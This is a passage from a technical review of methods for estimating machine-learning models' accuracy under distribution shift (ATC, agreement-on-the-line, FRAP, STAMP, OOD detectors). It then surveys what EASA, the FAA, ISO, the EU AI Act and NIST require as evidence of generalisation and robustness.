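| FMoW satellite images | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 18.3 |

The last two rows come from tests in which the classes stay the same but their contents change, as when a model learns "dog" from some breeds and is tested on others. ATC beats average confidence there too, but an error of 18 points is too large for most decisions about whether to keep using a model.

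Garg and colleagues also analysed a simple classifier that relies on one genuine feature and one shortcut. ATC estimates its accuracy correctly when only the reliability of the shortcut changes, but overestimates it when the strongest values of the genuine feature disappear from the new data.

### Counting agreements

*Agreement-on-the-Line* uses several networks instead of one. It builds on the finding that nominal and off-nominal accuracy often follow a line on the probit scale. The method has four steps:

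1. Measure each network's accuracy on labelled data from the training distribution.
2. For every pair of networks, measure how often the two give the same answer, first on the familiar data and then on the new, unlabelled data.
3. Convert these shares to the probit scale and fit a line to them.
4. If the points lie close to the line, use its slope and intercept to convert each network's nominal accuracy into an estimate of its accuracy on the new data.

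For ImageNetV2, the agreement line has a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. A nominal accuracy of 80% has a probit of 0.842, so the estimated accuracy on ImageNetV2 is Φ(0.972 × 0.842 − 0.274), or 70.7%. The true accuracy line for the same networks gives 68.7%, so the estimate is 2 percentage points too high.

The next table compares the average errors, in points, of a refined version of this method with those of ATC. The refined version also uses each network's agreement with the others.

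| New data | Agreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| FMoW satellite images | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.5 | 11.9 |
| iWildCam | 5.0 | 12.1 |

An advantage of using agreement is that a developer can tell from a poor linear fit not to rely on the estimate. On Camelyon17, for example, the R² of the agreement line was only 0.23. But even a close fit doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. The paper claims an average error of at most 2 points wherever agreement follows a line, yet the error on CIFAR-10.2 was 3.9 points with an R² of 0.996. The slopes of the agreement and accuracy lines matched only for neural networks, so the method is unsuitable for other models, such as decision trees.

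Developers can save computation by comparing saved versions of one network from different stages of its training. This method gave average errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set, and 3.6 points on ImageNetV2.

Networks can also agree because they make the same mistake. If every network recognises collapsed lungs by the chest tubes, they may all classify an untreated patient as healthy. When the provider reclassifies newsletters, the spam filters' accuracy drops by 20 points, but their agreement with each other doesn't change.

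When a model's accuracy is 80%, an estimate from 100 independent labelled cases is off by 3.2 points on average. About 34 such cases would match the 5.5-point error on Camelyon17, but matching the 1.3-point error on FMoW would take about 600. A hospital that can have a pathologist check a hundred images from different patients probably shouldn't rely on agreement alone.

### Methods from 2026

Li, Zhao and colleagues propose FRAP, which needs unlabelled data from the new conditions and labelled data from the old ones. It also uses a general model, such as CLIP, to check the predictions of the model under test. FRAP first rescales the general model's probabilities until they resemble those of the tested model. It then averages the two sets of predictions, giving more weight to the more confident model, and measures how closely the tested model matches the average. As in ATC, a threshold set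 on labelled data from the old conditions is used to convert these measurements into an estimated error rate.

Across 18 tests, FRAP's average error was 6.5 points, compared with 6.7 for the best earlier method and about 8.5 for ATC. It was the most accurate method on only 6 of the 18. On newly collected CIFAR-10 pictures, FRAP's error was 2 points and ATC's was 12, but on handwritten digits FRAP's error was 12 points, compared with only 2 for average confidence. Replacing CLIP's predictions with random ones still gave an average error of 8.1 points, slightly less than ATC's, so some of the improvement comes from other parts of the procedure.

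Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, use no data from the new conditions at all. Their score compares how much a model's output changes between two X-rays of the same patient with how much it changes between X-rays of different patients:

STAMP = 1 − (mean squared difference, same patient) / (mean squared difference, different patients).

A high score means that the output depends more on the patient than on incidental details of the image. The score ranks models but doesn't estimate their accuracy. Across 44 chest X-ray models, its rank correlation with performance was 0.84 to 0.86 on three outside data sets, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. On a fourth, which covers only pneumonia, the correlation was 0.31, but using only the models' pneumonia output raised it to 0.66.

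The labelled test score ranked the X-ray models slightly better on average than STAMP did, with a correlation of 0.73 against 0.72. STAMP is therefore most useful where labels are scarce. For 27 ImageNet models, however, it still predicted off-nominal accuracy after the researchers allowed for nominal accuracy. STAMP can't detect a loss in use, because its calculation doesn't use the new data. Its formula as printed, which adds a tiny constant to the denominator, would also give a perfect 1 to a model that produces identical output for every X-ray. Mahbub and Biswas list such constant outputs among the method's failure cases.

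In *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, Monin (2026) tried to forecast a drop in performance during training. He trained small networks to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, using images with a coloured pixel in the corner that revealed the correct group. A second, simple model used quantities such as the loss, the confidence and the size of the parameter changes over the last 100 training steps to predict whether a lasting gap of more than 5 points between accuracy with and without the pixel would open within the next 200 steps.

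The forecasts were right 74% of the time on a balanced set, where guessing gives 50%. Labelled pictures without the pixel are needed to identify past failures when building the forecaster, but not when running it. Accuracy dropped to 58% when Monin applied it to a different type of network without retraining, although forecasts based only on confidence-related measurements carried over better. The experiment used one artificial shortcut, so it gives little indication of how well the method would work for a large model with unknown shortcuts.

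### A large shift can be harmless

Many monitoring systems compare the distribution of new inputs with that of old ones and raise an alarm when the two differ. With enough data, a trivial difference can set off the alarm. If average image brightness changes by a twentieth of a standard deviation, a test comparing two sets of 5,000 images each will typically give a p-value of about 0.01, even if the change affects no prediction.

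Even a very large shift in the data can leave a model's performance intact. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested a tumour classifier on Camelyon17, a dataset it had not been trained on. Three hospitals that used the same scanner served as the reference, and two hospitals that used other scanners were compared with them. On two measures of distance, both of these hospitals differed from the reference by about 25 times the normal variation within it. The AUC fell by about 0.25 at one of them but rose slightly at the other. On a third measure, the Mahalanobis distance, the hospital where the AUC rose had shifted twice as far as the one where it fell.

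Guan and Zhou therefore propose monitoring the outputs too. Their index is the average distance of the predicted tumour probability p_i from 0.5, multiplied by 2:

C = (2/n) Σ |p_i − 0.5|.

The index C fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the hospital where performance dropped, and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at the other. This pattern held in all 20 batches of images from each hospital. But batches from the same hospital share a scanner and staining, so they amount to two independent cases, and random guesses about whether performance had dropped would be right in both a quarter of the time. The index would also miss a drop in performance if the model became confidently wrong. A model that gave every answer a probability of 95% would have a C of 0.9 whether its answers were all right or all wrong.

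### A loss without unfamiliar inputs

*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a small-satellite test of a learned controller that had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. A second program, called a watchdog, used the controller's internal activity to predict whether the controller would meet both requirements. The researchers had fitted the watchdog to simulations, and it also produced an outlier score that measured how far the current situation was from those simulations.

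On the flight data, the watchdog's predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, and the satellite missed the pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds. The outlier score stayed low throughout, so an alarm for unfamiliar inputs would have given no warning. The low score was arguably correct, because the conditions were familiar. The Sun had moved close to the target direction, as it did in the simulations, and the controller rightly turned the sensor away from it, which conflicted with the pointing requirement.

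A warning of nearly six minutes could be useful to an operator, but a single example doesn't show how often the watchdog would raise a false alarm or miss a failure.

### Do OOD detectors answer the right question?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors evaluate one input at a time. Most use an ordinary classifier and flag an input if the classifier is uncertain or if the features it computes are far from those of the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that neither signal means that an input is OOD.

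A classifier for cats and dogs can be uncertain about a blurred photograph of a cat, even if its training data contained many like it. It can also be confident that a picture of an aeroplane shows a dog, because it has to divide its probability between the two animals. Distances between features can mislead in a similar way. If a network learned to separate cows from camels, its features may not capture what distinguishes a horse from a cow, so a horse's features can be close to those of cows. An oddly posed camel may have features far from those of all other examples, even though it comes from the training distribution.

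The 2025 paper concludes that these errors are irreducible, because the methods measure something other than membership of the training distribution. It finds that larger models, more data, combinations of the two signals and training on example outliers don't solve the problem. Generative models, which try to estimate how probable an input is under the training distribution, don't rely on a classifier but have their own fundamental limitations.

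The case for using such detectors anyway is mostly practical. Guan and Zhou defend shift detection as an early warning that something has changed, to be followed by a check of the outputs. Hobbs and colleagues use the outlier score to judge whether the watchdog's predictions apply to the current situation. A detector can arguably be useful even if it doesn't identify OOD inputs. For example, one that sends uncertain X-rays to a radiologist can prevent mistakes whether or not those images are unfamiliar.

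Much of the criticism still stands under this last argument, because the detector is valued for finding likely mistakes instead of unfamiliar inputs. The argument also doesn't cover the aeroplane that the classifier confidently labels a dog. Developers who use a detector this way should test it on the model's actual mistakes, including the confident ones, because a high score for separating two image collections doesn't show how many mistakes the detector would catch.

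## What evidence do regulators and standards ask for?

Regulators must decide whether a model is safe enough to enter service, even though the tests and detectors described above are imperfect. Aviation is the most useful example because EASA sets separate requirements for generalisation, stability and robustness.

Aviation's traditional checks reveal little about a neural network. Engineers normally trace each part of a program to a written requirement and check that their tests run all of the code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can achieve 100% coverage of a network, because every input involves all the neurons to some degree. Engineers also cannot trace an individual parameter to a requirement.

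### EASA's objectives

EASA's 2024 concept paper, which is guidance rather than law, describes the evidence the agency expects. Five of the paper's objectives directly concern generalisation, stability and robustness.

| Objective | What the applicant should provide |
|---|---|
| LM-04 | A numerical bound on the generalisation gap |
| LM-14 | A check of that bound on the test data |
| LM-11 | An analysis of the stability of training |
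| LM-12 | Tests of the trained model's stability over the whole ODD |
| LM-13 | Tests of robustness in adverse conditions |

EASA gives no general figures for acceptable stability and robustness, because the right levels depend on the use. Applicants choose the levels and document them when planning the training.

For LM-04, an applicant might claim with 95% confidence that the generalisation gap is below 2 percentage points. If the training error is 1% and the model errs on 24 of 1,000 independent test cases, the measured gap is 1.4 points. But the true error could be as high as 3.4%, which would make the gap 2.4 points, so the test doesn't confirm the claim. The same error rate on 10,000 cases would confirm it, because the upper limit on the true error would fall to about 2.7% and the gap would be at most about 1.7 points.

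Developers can supply this evidence today if they can obtain a large, separate test set. EASA accepts this approach while bounds from training data remain too loose for most large models. But if developers calculate the LM-04 bound from the test set, checking it on the same set for LM-14 only repeats the calculation. A second test set would make the check informative.

LM-11 covers changes to the training data, such as replaced examples, added noise and wrong labels, as well as random starting values and different training settings. Developers can supply this evidence by retraining the model several times, if they have the resources. EASA does not specify which data they should use to compare the retrained models, and the choice can affect how stable the models appear. For example, the 50 ResNets described earlier were almost equally accurate on ordinary pictures but varied in accuracy on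 pixelated ones.

For LM-12, applicants test whether expected disturbances, such as sensor noise, change the model's output. The disturbances should be of a size that occurs in the ODD, and the tests should include nominal, edge and corner cases. A developer can test a sample, but covering the whole ODD quickly becomes impractical as the number of parameters grows. A domain with ten parameters has 1,024 corners, and one with twenty has more than a million, not counting interior points.

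LM-13 calls for three kinds of test: adverse conditions within the ODD (such as snow or fog for a camera), OOD cases, and "adversarial" cases, which lie outside the written requirements but might still make the model misbehave. Developers can run all three today, but EASA doesn't specify how many OOD cases to test or how far these should lie from the training data, so two applicants could meet the objective with very different tests.

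EASA considers formal verification promising for LM-13 but concedes that it currently works only around individual inputs. The National Academies are more pessimistic, saying that the methods cover only narrow classes of alteration and do not scale to large networks, which forces developers to rely on testing. EASA also suggests using optimisation to search for inputs that cause the model to make errors, then retraining on them. Developers would need to find new inputs of this kind to measure the improvement, since the model has trained on the old ones.

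The guidance largely leaves the choice of methods to applicants. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, a 2026 paper, notes that regulators have not yet issued guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting these objectives.

### Limits on what EASA will accept

Aviation engineers assign each component an assurance level according to how serious its failure could be. Level A is for potentially catastrophic failures, and levels B, C and D are for progressively less serious ones. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will not accept learned components at levels A or B at first, because operational experience is limited and accepted methods of assurance are lacking. EASA restricts unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, to level D or its equivalents. It does not accept models that continue to learn in use.

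Testing alone could not easily justify the higher levels. European guidance for large aeroplanes generally allows fewer than one "major" failure, the kind associated with level C, per 100,000 flight hours, and fewer than one "hazardous" failure, the kind associated with level B, per 10 million hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating these rates with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 and 30 million hours without a failure. The comparison is rough, because an assurance level determines how rigorously engineers must develop a component and does not itself set a failure rate.

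### From guidance to rules

EASA published its first proposal for AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal consists of detailed specifications, acceptable ways of complying with them and guidance material. EASA presents it as a response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act.

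The proposal keeps the concept paper's focus on systems that assist people or work with them, and covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The main change is that it is proposed regulatory material, whereas the concept paper described what EASA expects. The proposal is general, and a second one will adapt the framework to individual areas of aviation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) gave 2026 as the planned date.

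The public comment period closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not published its responses, so the specifications could change. Meanwhile, EASA can agree special conditions for individual applications, based on the concept paper.

In June, EASA (2026) also released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, the method behind the spacecraft controllers discussed earlier, and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. That user may be unable to step in when the model fails, so evidence of how the model behaves in off-nominal conditions becomes more important.

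### The joint standard and the American approach

The standards bodies EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States are writing a joint standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. European and US regulators could both accept it as a way to show compliance, as they already do with a standard for conventional aviation software.

EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Bezzecchi and colleagues had expected it in mid-2026. Supporting documents on use cases and reinforcement learning are due in June 2027. The first edition will cover only levels C and D because the working group has not agreed on guidance for A and B.

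The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), thinks that the draft puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the finished model. In meetings with industry, it has described six characteristics for which applicants should set requirements and provide evidence:

- precision, or how closely the outputs match the expected ones in the data;
- behaviour inside and outside the ODD;
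- expected error in use;
- statistical confidence in the output;
- sensitivity to changes in the input;
- completeness of the data over the range of valid inputs.

This list has no direct counterpart to LM-11. If the FAA approves one fixed model, differences between retrained copies can't affect an aircraft that carries only that model. But if equally accurate copies behave differently in fog, the developer needs to test the approved copy in fog. Training stability also matters when the developer replaces the model with a retrained one.

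Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing a slower algorithm. Collins described the network and its ODD, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA then agreed in writing on how such evidence could satisfy its existing requirements. The use is low-risk, with the component at level D and the pilot making the decision, so the agreement is weak evidence of what the FAA would accept for a network that controls an aircraft. Cofer, one of the paper's three authors, works for Collins.

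The case was also favourable because the original algorithm could presumably calculate the right answer for as many test inputs as Collins needed, whereas a camera system has no such source of correct answers. EASA normally prefers real test data, but when a network replaces a detailed model, it allows the test set to consist entirely of that model's outputs.

### ISO's procedure from design to retirement

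ISO's draft 24029-3 describes a procedure for the whole life of a neural network and is not specific to aviation. At the start, developers state which perturbations the system should withstand, how strong these may be and why. They also set and justify thresholds. If they set none then, they must do so during design, using a baseline measurement of performance.

That second option needs care. If a first version loses 18 points of accuracy in fog and the team then sets the limit at 20, the model will probably pass, but this doesn't show that a loss of 20 points is safe. The team has to justify the limit by the consequences of the model's mistakes.

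Before release, developers measure the performance loss from each perturbation separately where possible, and then from meaningful combinations. They compare the result in each part of the domain with its own threshold, so good results in clear weather can't compensate for bad ones in fog. This is feasible today for perturbations that developers can simulate or photograph, although there are too many combinations to test them all.

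ISO also recommends testing the network again after moving it to its final hardware, which may use less precise numbers. Such small changes can matter. For example, the simulation of a collapsing star crashed much sooner with one program than with another.

Operators must also check the model regularly in use against the same thresholds, and these checks also require the correct answers for new cases. With 200 newly labelled cases and an accuracy of 78%, the 95% margin of error is 5.7 percentage points, so a further loss of 3 points could easily go unnoticed. If the network keeps learning, developers must test every updated version on both the old and the new data. EASA avoids this problem by not accepting such systems.

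ISO circulated the text for comment as a Draft International Standard on 8 December 2025. At that stage, it could not be cited as an International Standard.

### The EU AI Act and the NIST framework

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is much less specific than EASA's objectives or ISO's draft. Providers of high-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout the system's life. The instructions for use must include the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in itself or its surroundings. If it keeps learning, the provider must address the risk that biased outputs will feed back into its inputs.

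Article 15 sets no numerical thresholds and does not require a generalisation bound or a separate analysis of training stability. Providers can already report accuracy on a nominal test, but showing that resilience is "as high as possible" is harder because it depends on what other designs could achieve. The article does not apply directly to aircraft, but EU aviation rules have to take it into account, which is one purpose of NPA 2025-07.

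The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending the Act and the EU's main aviation regulation. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the final law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

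Under the voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), organisations should show that a system is valid and reliable, and document the limits of its generalisability beyond the conditions in which they developed it. The maker of a take-off model could already report that it has no data from airfields below sea level, but it can't document a limit that depends on something nobody recorded, such as air temperature in the earlier example. Companies that use another firm's language model usually don't know its training distribution, which makes its limits harder to document.

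### How much can a monitor make up for?

If developers can't prove that a model will work everywhere, they can add a monitor that hands control to a simpler system when conditions leave the ODD. An FAA-sponsored report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), considers this approach and current verification methods. It concludes that safe use in critical systems still requires significant advances in assurance and certification, and recommends more research on real-time monitoring. The report was published in June 2026, but its research ended in September 2024, so it doesn't reflect the latest methods.

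The National Academies note that a monitor often depends on the same kind of error-prone sensing as the model. For example, a car that may drive only in good weather might use a camera and a second network to detect fog. Detecting new kinds of object is no more certain, because of the limits of learned features described earlier. The National Academies add that systems on open roads will encounter new objects even inside their ODD, so checking that a system is within its ODD is not enough.

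An imperfect monitor can still help considerably. The car's vision system in the earlier example errs on 2% of clear images and 22% of foggy ones, which gives an overall error of 14% in a valley where 60% of images show fog. If a monitor switches the system off for 95% of foggy images and, by mistake, for 2% of clear ones, the error while the system is on falls to about 3.4%, but the system is off 58% of the time.

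That figure holds only if the vision system does no worse on foggy images that the monitor misses than on other foggy images. If it got all of the missed images wrong, the error would be about 9%. Developers can measure this by testing the monitor and the vision system on the same labelled cases, but only for conditions they already know to include.
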